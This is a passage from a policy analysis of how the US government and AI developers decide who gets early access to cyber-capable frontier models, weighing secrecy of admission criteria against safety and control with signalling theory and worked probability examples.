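OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it had accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wide release. OpenAI's own cyber program also keeps some tools from defenders, so the objection must be partly about who controls the list. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July (Fortune, 2026), 13 days after the preview began, so a firm that missed the preview probably lost little.

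### CNBC's report and the White House's denial

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the government was taking over decisions about access that had belonged to the developers. A White House official replied that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases and that the companies' participation is voluntary.

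The report and the denial could both be accurate, because CNBC's sources described which organisations get early access, while the official was referring to releases. A government could let a developer decide when to release a model and still press it to remove some organisations from its partner list. The word "voluntary" also offers little reassurance to a developer that has just seen the government force a rival's models offline.

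Later accounts of the same report differ on how settled the change was. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* states that partner lists "now require government approval", while Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reports that future rollouts could require it. The weaker claim is safer because the evidence comes from two anonymous sources.

Both accounts connect the change with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. The executive order calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, but doesn't give it any part in choosing who may use a model. If CNBC's sources are right, Gold Eagle took on that role anyway. It would have some relevant knowledge, since officials who see which flaws remain unfixed should have a good idea of who needs help finding them.

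### A finished framework that nobody published

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and that the public and much of the industry still didn't know, among other things, who the trusted partners were.

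Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the government's 30-day review. The models would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from various parts of the administration would take part. These rules cover how the government handles a model before partners get it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the partners would be or whether any foreign government could qualify.

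Companies still wanted to join. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* had advised would-be partners to engage carefully with the government, warning that they might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration. The advice helps a company decide whether it wants to be a partner, but doesn't help it estimate its chances of being chosen.

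On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the president to publish the framework and to make the process of developing it transparent (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still private a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

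Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, until US officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The request is one of the few public clues to how officials rank potential partners. The institute belongs to a close ally and exists to make models safer, so the decision to make it wait seems to have depended more on nationality than on trustworthiness.

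Since then the administration and the developers have concentrated on other commitments. On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Its steps include internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 3 December the two sides set deadlines, including one to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). None of the reported commitments covers early access, although an auditor with a broad enough mandate could check how a developer chose its partners. In early December there was still no sign of a public framework or partner list.

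### Joint review for Specialized Access

Anthropic's highest cyber tier, Specialized Access, is the clearest case of the government taking part in a program that outsiders can apply to. Anthropic reviews applications "in collaboration with the US government". It publishes basic conditions for the tier, so applicants know somewhat more about it than about the White House's list.

"Collaboration" could cover very different arrangements. Officials might only check whether an applicant is under sanctions, and a firm could predict that result by looking itself up on the sanctions lists. They might instead hold a veto over every applicant, which a firm couldn't prepare for.

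It is also unclear whether this review is part of the executive order's framework. The order's partners get covered models early, while Specialized Access can give an organisation looser safeguards on a model the public already uses. The government's role may therefore have expanded beyond early access, or it may come from a separate agreement with Anthropic.

Joint review could be uncomfortable for applicants outside the United States. A German grid operator would have to explain which parts of its network it wants to attack and why weaker tools aren't enough. If Anthropic passes that explanation on, US officials will learn much about where the operator expects to find weaknesses. The operator might accept sharing this with an ally, or it might not apply and leave the weaknesses untested.

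| | GPT-5.6 preview | Trusted partners under the order | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Received the names; approved each customer, according to Altman | Selects partners with the developer | Reviews applications with Anthropic |
| Who has the last word | The government, if Altman's memo is right | Not stated | Not stated |
| Published criteria | None | A purpose, but no test | Authority to test; a need that the lower tier can't meet |
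| What a rejected firm can do | Wait for general release | Nothing under the order itself | Reapply to Anthropic after seven days |

### What the government can add

An intelligence agency may know things about an applicant that Anthropic could never find in certificates, client reports and identity documents. It may know, for example, that a testing firm's main investor is a front for a hostile state. Secret evidence can also count in a firm's favour. If the NSA finds that attackers have broken into the networks of several water companies, it could ask a developer to move those companies up the queue, without announcing the break-ins.

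The other main argument concerns accountability. When a model can find flaws in much of the world's software, the choice of who may use it affects people who are not the developer's customers. A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, while officials answer to Congress, inspectors general and eventually voters. CNBC noted that when Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got access themselves, they had often included major enterprise customers. A government can also compare several developers' programs and notice gaps, for example if they all admitted banks but none admitted small-town hospitals.

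This argument depends on people being able to see what the officials did. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers have criticized the overall approach as "ad-hoc". But they would find it hard to challenge the choice of a particular partner if they didn't know who the partners were. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders cannot verify the process and must take the word of the White House and the companies. The accountability is mostly potential for now, but it could become real fairly easily, for example if a congressional committee received the full list of partners in private and the public received totals by sector.

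### Favouritism, incumbents and delay

If the list is private and has no published criteria, officials could admit a donor's company or leave out a critic's and cite national security either way. No public evidence shows that they have done this to any partner. The government's treatment of developers gives more reason to worry about politics. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the government as singling out Anthropic to demonstrate its own power. Officials willing to make an example of a developer might also treat its closest partners with suspicion.

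Incumbents can gain even if every official is honest. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August discussions. Firms that want to use models, rather than build them, face a similar problem. A defence contractor with a Washington office can ask around until it learns whom to call. A small testing firm in Nebraska has no public instructions to follow, so it would probably lose to the contractor even if officials would have preferred the smaller firm.

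Delaying access also has drawbacks. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access undercut the administration's own strategy for winning the AI race. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. Holding a model back from American defenders does less good once attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. This is a good argument for short previews, but it applies equally to delays that developers impose on their own.

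### A water-security firm missing from the list

A hypothetical firm with 12 staff tests the control systems of small water companies in Ohio. Its clients have authorised the tests in writing, and it can describe work that the model won't do with its current access. The firm meets Anthropic's published conditions for Specialized Access, and Anthropic's reviewers want to admit it. In this example, officials also check applicants against a list of trusted partners, and the firm isn't on it.

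Officials may have left the firm off the list because they have damaging information about one of its engineers. If so, the government's involvement has worked as it should, since Anthropic had no way of finding this out. But it is much more likely that the officials have never heard of the firm. An approved list doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it shows only who was approved, not why others are missing.

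Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 firms meet Anthropic's criteria, 10 of them are dangerous, and US intelligence knows about 6 of the 10. If officials could only object, they would block those 6, and the other 994 firms would get access, including 4 dangerous ones. If officials instead had to approve firms, and chose 100 of the other 994 without knowing which were dangerous, the expected number of dangerous firms admitted would fall from 4 to about 0.4, but about 890 harmless firms would lose access.

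The approved list is therefore safer, but the additional safety comes from admitting fewer firms, not from secret intelligence. Anthropic could get the same benefit by accepting the government's 6 objections and then capping the number of members itself. The government's secret intelligence supports giving it a power to object, which is much narrower than a power to choose. Keeping out 890 defenders might be worthwhile for two weeks while a developer tests a new model's safeguards, but it would be very hard to justify for a year.

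The Ohio firm would also struggle to find anyone responsible. Anthropic could truthfully tell it that officials hadn't approved its application. The White House could repeat that it doesn't approve releases and that participation is voluntary. The firm's best option might be to ask its member of Congress to inquire, though that works better for people who already have a connection there. The firm could point out that the executive order tells CISA to help local utilities, but neither it nor its clients could enforce that instruction.

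If only Anthropic had refused the firm, the firm could have tried OpenAI. When both developers follow the same government list, one official's mistake can exclude the firm from every leading American model. A shared list also helps stop a real spy, who would otherwise apply to each developer until one approved them by mistake.

The US government can already refuse people security clearances on secret grounds while giving them some means of contesting the decision. Under a 1995 executive order, someone who is refused a clearance generally gets a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. They can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Agency heads can skip these steps in exceptional cases.

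Officials could adapt this for AI models by giving one named office ten working days to object to an applicant a developer wants to admit. If the office didn't object, the developer could admit the applicant, and the unknown firm in Ohio would have access within two weeks. If it did object, a panel with security clearances could read the file. A firm rejected because of a false tip might never learn what the accusation was, but someone outside the office would at least have checked the evidence.

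## What admission rules reveal about a program's purpose

On 1 September 2026, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to obtain the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the public shouldn't blindly trust the administration to act in good faith, because it has used its regulatory power to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies before.

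Allen relies partly on the administration's record. But many people find secret rules suspicious even when they know nothing about the gatekeeper's past. For access programs, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If a program serves safety, the people running it can state what makes a user safe.
2. If a program serves control, they gain from keeping their choices open.
3. So undisclosed criteria point to control.

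Secret admission criteria only make it more likely that a program serves control rather than safety. Some safety-serving programs may also keep their criteria secret, but the inference holds as long as secrecy is noticeably more common among programs that serve control. Secrecy can also have innocent explanations that could weaken the argument, such as security, haste, legal caution and disorganisation.

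### Could a safety-serving developer state its criteria?

Whether a developer needs written admission criteria depends partly on the size of the program. A few experienced people can choose eleven partners without writing anything down, but that won't work for thousands of applicants. OpenAI wants to automate its decisions, and software can't apply criteria that nobody has put into words. The developer of a large program could therefore probably state its criteria, and the main question is why it would keep them private.

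Security is a better reason to hide the warning signs reviewers look for than to hide the basic conditions of entry, but a case from June shows how hard it can be to tell a security reason from a commercial one. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards passed risky requests to an older model. Users got a notice if the request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not if Anthropic suspected distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to copy its abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made these downgrades visible two days after the launch.

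Anthropic had a reasonable security motive for staying silent, since anyone copying the model would change tactics if they knew they had been noticed. But distillation also threatens Anthropic's sales, and the restriction on it was the only one of the four that the company hid. The quick reversal suggests that Anthropic could manage without the secrecy.

The need to move quickly is a better excuse for incomplete admission rules in a new program than in an old one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. A developer that believes this has reason to admit defenders first and write the rules later. In April OpenAI also described a general policy of releasing systems carefully and improving them as it learns, and early rules are bound to be incomplete under such a policy.

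This fits Project Glasswing fairly well, since Anthropic published detailed rules for its tiers within the year, but not the White House framework, which officials still hadn't published four months after finishing it.

Lawyers may also advise against publishing criteria. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, and a developer that promised access to every firm with two certified testers might worry that a firm it refused would make a similar complaint. But a developer can avoid most of this risk by stating that meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do. Legal caution is therefore a much weaker explanation for leaving out the criteria than for leaving out a guarantee.

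Finally, there may be no agreed criteria to publish. The sales team might have admitted some members and the safety team others, without anyone reconciling their reasons. The out-of-date notice on Anthropic's help page and OpenAI's mistaken approvals don't look planned. Outsiders can rarely rule out disorganisation, which is probably about as common in programs that serve control as in those that serve safety.

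### What a control-serving developer gains from silence

A developer with no published eligibility criteria can admit a bank the week the bank renews its contract, and exclude a startup that may become a competitor next year, without breaking any rule. It can also later admit the startup if the startup agrees to build its product on the developer's models. Published criteria would make these decisions harder to defend, so the second premise seems broadly right.

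This developer also has reasons to publish its criteria, though. Companies that can't predict whether they will get access may build on a rival's model instead. A competitor that is left out may complain to the antitrust authorities, and a published list of neutral-sounding conditions would then help the developer's lawyers, so legal caution favours publishing in this case.

Openness can also be a selling point. OpenAI promised clear and objective criteria one week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI officials pointed out that they had announced their own program months earlier. The promise may have been sincere, but any developer whose main rival picks its partners in private also has a commercial reason to promise open criteria.

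A developer that restricts access for control usually benefits from keeping its admission rules secret, but a developer that restricts access for safety sometimes has good reasons to do the same. Secrecy is therefore some evidence that a program serves control, but not strong evidence, especially in the program's first few months.

### Published rules can have favourites too

The inference does not work in reverse, because published criteria are weak evidence that a program serves safety. A developer can easily put a list of conditions on a help page, and it can write them to suit the applicants it already wants.

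Suppose a developer sells a tool that scans code for flaws, and its most troublesome competitor is a three-year-old company with 40 staff. The developer publishes a rule that applicants for model access must have been in business for five years and employ at least 100 people, and explains that both are signs of a stable organisation. Everyone can read the rule and every decision follows it, but it excludes the competitor. An outsider could object only that the rule isn't relevant, because a younger and smaller firm with equally good security would be no more dangerous.

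A published admission rule reveals more about a developer if breaking the rule would hurt the developer. A developer that promised to admit every firm meeting six conditions would risk legal trouble and bad press if it turned away a firm that met them. Adding that approval remains at the developer's discretion removes most of that risk, and with it most of what the promise could have shown about the developer.

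A developer could make it harder to tailor the criteria to its own interests by letting someone else write them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that developers can sort their own systems into tiers quickly, but without independent verification. They propose that an outside body publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence required and the conditions of access. Outside bodies have favourites too, but an AI safety institute has no commercial interest in favouring a particular product, such as a scanning tool.

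### Spence on when a signal works

Economists have a standard account of which actions reveal something hidden about the person who takes them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can't tell before hiring which applicants will be productive. Applicants can get an education to impress the employer, but this helps the employer only if productive applicants can get one with less money or effort. If everyone needs the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

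In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A level of education *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. The results depend on where the employer sets that level.

| Education required for the higher wage | Less productive applicant's wage minus cost | More productive applicant's wage minus cost | Who gets the education |
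|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody |

An applicant who skips education gets 1, so education is worth getting only when the figure in the table is above 1. Education separates the two groups if the required level is between 1 and 2. Below 1, it requires so little that everyone gets it. An employer who set the level at 0.5 would soon notice that many educated employees weren't worth 2.

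A developer can easily publish a help page with a disclaimer whatever its program's purpose, so outsiders learn little about that purpose from seeing one.

Admitting a qualified rival is a better sign that a program serves safety, because a developer using the program for control has more to lose by doing it. Any developer might lose some sales by helping a competitor, but one that wants safety also gets something in return, since the competitor's software and its users become safer. A developer that wants control would be giving away the advantage the program exists to protect.

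Google's inclusion in Project Glasswing is weak evidence that Anthropic would admit a competitor against its own commercial interests. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Google is also a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Anthropic loses less by helping Google than it would by helping an ordinary competitor. On launch day, Willison wrote that it would be great to see OpenAI involved as well. Anthropic would have given up more by inviting OpenAI, but leaving it out isn't good evidence that the program's purpose is control. Leicht's *Cut Off* lists theft and distillation among the risks that could keep access to models narrow, and another AI developer is unusually well placed to copy a model.

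Anthropic admitted Cycode to the Cyber Verification Program even though Cycode sells code-scanning tools that overlap with Anthropic's own Claude Security. This is some evidence that the program isn't meant to exclude competitors, although Cycode presumably also pays to use Claude. Cycode is a clearer test than a rival AI developer would be because it doesn't train frontier models.

### Other ways to pay for credibility

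CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in 2023 and applied them to AI. A developer can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as an unconditional promise to give reasons for every refusal. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for instance by building a system that lets outsiders inspect its decisions. It can take on a recurring cost, such as a yearly audit of refusals. Or it can pay an upfront cost that it may recover later.

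In September OpenAI committed $1 billion, its largest gift to defenders, to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. Who receives the money is better evidence of the program's purpose than the total, because OpenAI may earn some of it back. Suppose that subsidising a hospital chain costs OpenAI $40,000, and that the chain has a 50% chance of becoming a customer worth $100,000 in profit. OpenAI can expect to gain $10,000, so it would make the offer whatever the program was for. Giving the same subsidy to a rural water company that will never have a budget for AI is stronger evidence that the program is meant to help defenders, because OpenAI can expect to lose the whole $40,000.

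Anthropic made a concession when it loosened the confidentiality agreements in Glasswing, because this reduced the partners' head start. Tech Brew described Anthropic as under pressure at the time, with rivals and government agencies watching. A developer whose aim was control might have given way under the same pressure, so the concession is weaker evidence of the program's purpose than an unprompted one would have been.

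Spence's model also leaves out reputation, because it assumes that many people send signals and that each is in the market too rarely to build one. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of very few gatekeepers and make admission decisions every week, so reputation matters to them. A control-serving developer might admit several harmless rivals now so that people trust it later, when it refuses a dangerous one. But a developer with a reputation to lose also has more reason to keep promises that are easy to make.

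In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage says this problem deserves urgent research for AI development as a whole. He argues that developers who can't tell whether others are a threat will cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody knows how often either kind of program publishes its criteria, so all the inputs here are made up. They are only meant to show how much different kinds of evidence could matter.

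Suppose there are 2,000 access programs, half serving safety and half serving control. Real programs mix the two, but separating them keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose 70% of the safety-serving programs and 40% of the control-serving ones publish their criteria, and that among those that publish, 5% of the safety-serving programs and 40% of the control-serving ones reject a rival of the developer that meets the criteria.

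| What an outsider sees | Programs serving safety | Programs serving control | Chance that the program serves safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| No published criteria | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Published criteria | 700 | 400 | 64% |
| Published criteria, then a qualified rival rejected | 35 | 160 | 18% |
| Published criteria, then a qualified rival admitted | 665 | 240 | 73% |

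An outsider who starts at even odds should move to 64% on seeing published criteria, because 700 of the 1,100 programs that publish serve safety. Silence lowers the figure to 33%. The rejection matters much more than either, taking the chance from 64% down to 18%:

0.64 × 0.05 ÷ (0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.40) ≈ 0.18

Admitting the rival raises the chance only to 73%. This is consistent with Spence, because an admission is stronger evidence the more it would hurt a control-serving developer, and in this example most control-serving programs also admit the rival, so it can't be much of a threat to them. If the rival were threatening enough that 80% of control-serving programs rejected it, only 80 of them would admit it, and an admission would raise the chance from 64% to 89%.

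The calculation assumes that, once we know a program's purpose, whether it publishes its criteria is no further evidence of how it treats qualified rivals. This could easily be false. Control-serving developers might publish criteria mainly when they have already written them to keep out the rivals they fear. They might then reject only 10% of the rivals that still qualified, because those would be harmless. In that case, a rejection would leave the chance at 47% instead of 18%.

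Disorganisation also weakens silence as evidence of a program's purpose. If half the programs of each kind were too disorganised to publish anything, 650 safety-serving programs and 800 control-serving ones would be silent. Silence would then lower the chance that a program serves safety only from 50% to 45%. A program's silence is therefore stronger evidence once the program has had time to get organised.

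### Four patterns of admission

A program may or may not publish its rules, and its decisions may or may not follow a pattern. Each of the four combinations has a reasonable explanation of both kinds.

| Pattern | Best safety explanation | Best control explanation | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and followed | The criteria track risk, and the developer accepts being bound by them | The developer chose criteria that its favourites already met | What the developer does to the rule when an unwelcome applicant qualifies |
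| Public but not followed | Reviewers learn of dangers that the criteria don't cover | The criteria are for show, and favourites get exceptions | Whether exceptions follow risks that reviewers recorded beforehand, or contracts and rivalries |
| Unpublished but predictable | Reviewers apply a sound private rulebook and hide it from attackers | Large customers and allies reliably get in | Who gets in when an applicant's security and its commercial value point in opposite directions |
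| Unpublished and unpredictable | The program is new, and its reviewers are still learning | The gatekeeper bargains with each applicant | Whether decisions become more regular, and reasons more available, as the program ages |

The timing of a rule change can help show whether the rule serves safety. If Anthropic raised its one-year minimum age for small testing firms just after a competitor reached that age, and gave no reason connected with risk, the change would be hard to explain by safety. If it left the rule alone and let the competitor in, the rule would look much more like a safety measure. Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access are public, but it publishes too little about its refusals for outsiders to know whether it follows those rules.

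A program can depart from its published criteria by refusing someone who meets them or by admitting someone who doesn't. A private warning about an applicant can explain a refusal much more easily than an admission. The individuals who have Daybreak Red "as an exception" might be famous researchers without a company, or friends of the firm. OpenAI could settle this without naming anyone by describing the kind of person who gets an exception.

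Selective enforcement is a related problem. Tunguz writes in *The Great Segmentation* that OpenAI cut off the coding company Cursor's API access on 12 November, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and cited earlier breaches of contract. SpaceX has its own AI division. Cursor had ordinary commercial access, not access through a vetted program, and the breaches may well have been serious. But if they came before the sale and the cutoff came after it, outsiders will wonder whether OpenAI would have enforced the contract against an independent Cursor. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other customers that broke the same terms.

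**Unpublished but predictable.** Glasswing's first partners roughly fit this pattern, since anyone who saw the list could guess that another giant software vendor had a better chance of admission than a small one. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie (2026), gives a technical reason for such a list. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, so it makes sense to let the makers of that software fix it first.

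The same reasoning implies a gap in systems where the model is weaker, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker with expert knowledge of one of these fields could make up for the model's weakness. A developer concerned with safety should therefore want specialists from these fields to have access, even if they bring in little revenue. In June Anthropic expanded into power, water and healthcare, which fits the safety explanation somewhat better than adding a second group of cloud companies would have.

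The admission rules for the White House's list of trusted partners are **unpublished and unpredictable**, at least from the outside. The best safety explanation is that officials rely on intelligence they can't reveal and are still working out how to use it. Leicht describes a less comfortable possibility. A spy agency may be breaking into foreign systems through software flaws that the makers haven't discovered. It would want to know which of those flaws a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone fixes them.

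If officials delayed defenders' access to protect their own means of attack, their purpose would be control, even though no company profited. The delay would leave everyone who runs the flawed software less protected. There is no public evidence that this has happened. An inspector general with a security clearance could check by comparing the delays with the agency's list of flaws, but ordinary observers could not.

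### Responsible caution or gatekeeping?

Writers who defend the restrictions mostly argue that the danger was real. Willison admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted. Anthropic had reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the fix in the project's public code history and saw that the surrounding code was about that old. He also quoted a leading Linux developer who had noticed that AI-written security reports had recently improved from worthless to good.

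*Mythos and AI enabled coups* also supports the restriction, calling it "a sensible move by a safety-conscious lab" that bought time to strengthen defences. Its support is more surprising, because people who worry about AI helping small groups seize power tend to dislike concentrated access.

Defenders of Anthropic can add that the narrow access didn't last. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it was working as quickly as it could towards a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and it released Fable 5 a week later. A developer that mainly wanted to protect its partners' head start would have had reason to wait. But a developer that mainly wanted money would also have released the model, because a public model brings in far more revenue than a restricted one.

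Schneier takes a position between the two camps. He considers Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness" and accepts that the company appears to be trying to act responsibly. But he objects that a private company is deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first. If it overlooks the software in a hospital, patients who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

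He also complains that the public can't check the basis for the decision. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but it didn't report how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. He proposes independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. None of these proposals depends on whether Anthropic's motives are good, so his argument is hard to answer by pointing to the company's sincerity.

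RUSI makes the most specific case that tiered access is a form of gatekeeping. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, including the vetting of experts. But it regards "trusted partner" as a political label used in place of a technical one, and warns that early access can become a barrier to competitors. Its comparison of EU and US rules also weakens the claim that secrecy is unavoidable. A published law gives the EU's AI Office the power to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, while the US order relies on a classified threshold. The comparison shows that a government can handle some sensitive AI work under public rules, but it doesn't prove that a partner list could be equally open, because it covers how officials examine models rather than how they choose partners.

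The Stimson Center is concerned about the precedent set by restricting access to Mythos. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right and doubts that Anthropic acted maliciously. But once the public accepts that a developer may decide in private who is safe enough for a powerful model, the Center argues, a less scrupulous company can claim the same right, and outsiders will have no established rules to hold it to. This objection would stand even if Anthropic had chosen every Glasswing partner perfectly.

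With so little evidence available, much of the disagreement probably comes from people's starting assumptions. Suppose two readers accept the invented publication rates above and learn that a program's criteria are secret. One trusts the gatekeeper and starts with a 75% chance that the program serves safety, then lowers it to 60%. The other starts at 25%, perhaps because of the record of retaliation that Allen describes, and ends at 14%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same fact, but they still disagree about whether the program is likely to serve safety.

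If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, both readers could check whether the framework sets any test for choosing partners or leaves the choice to officials.
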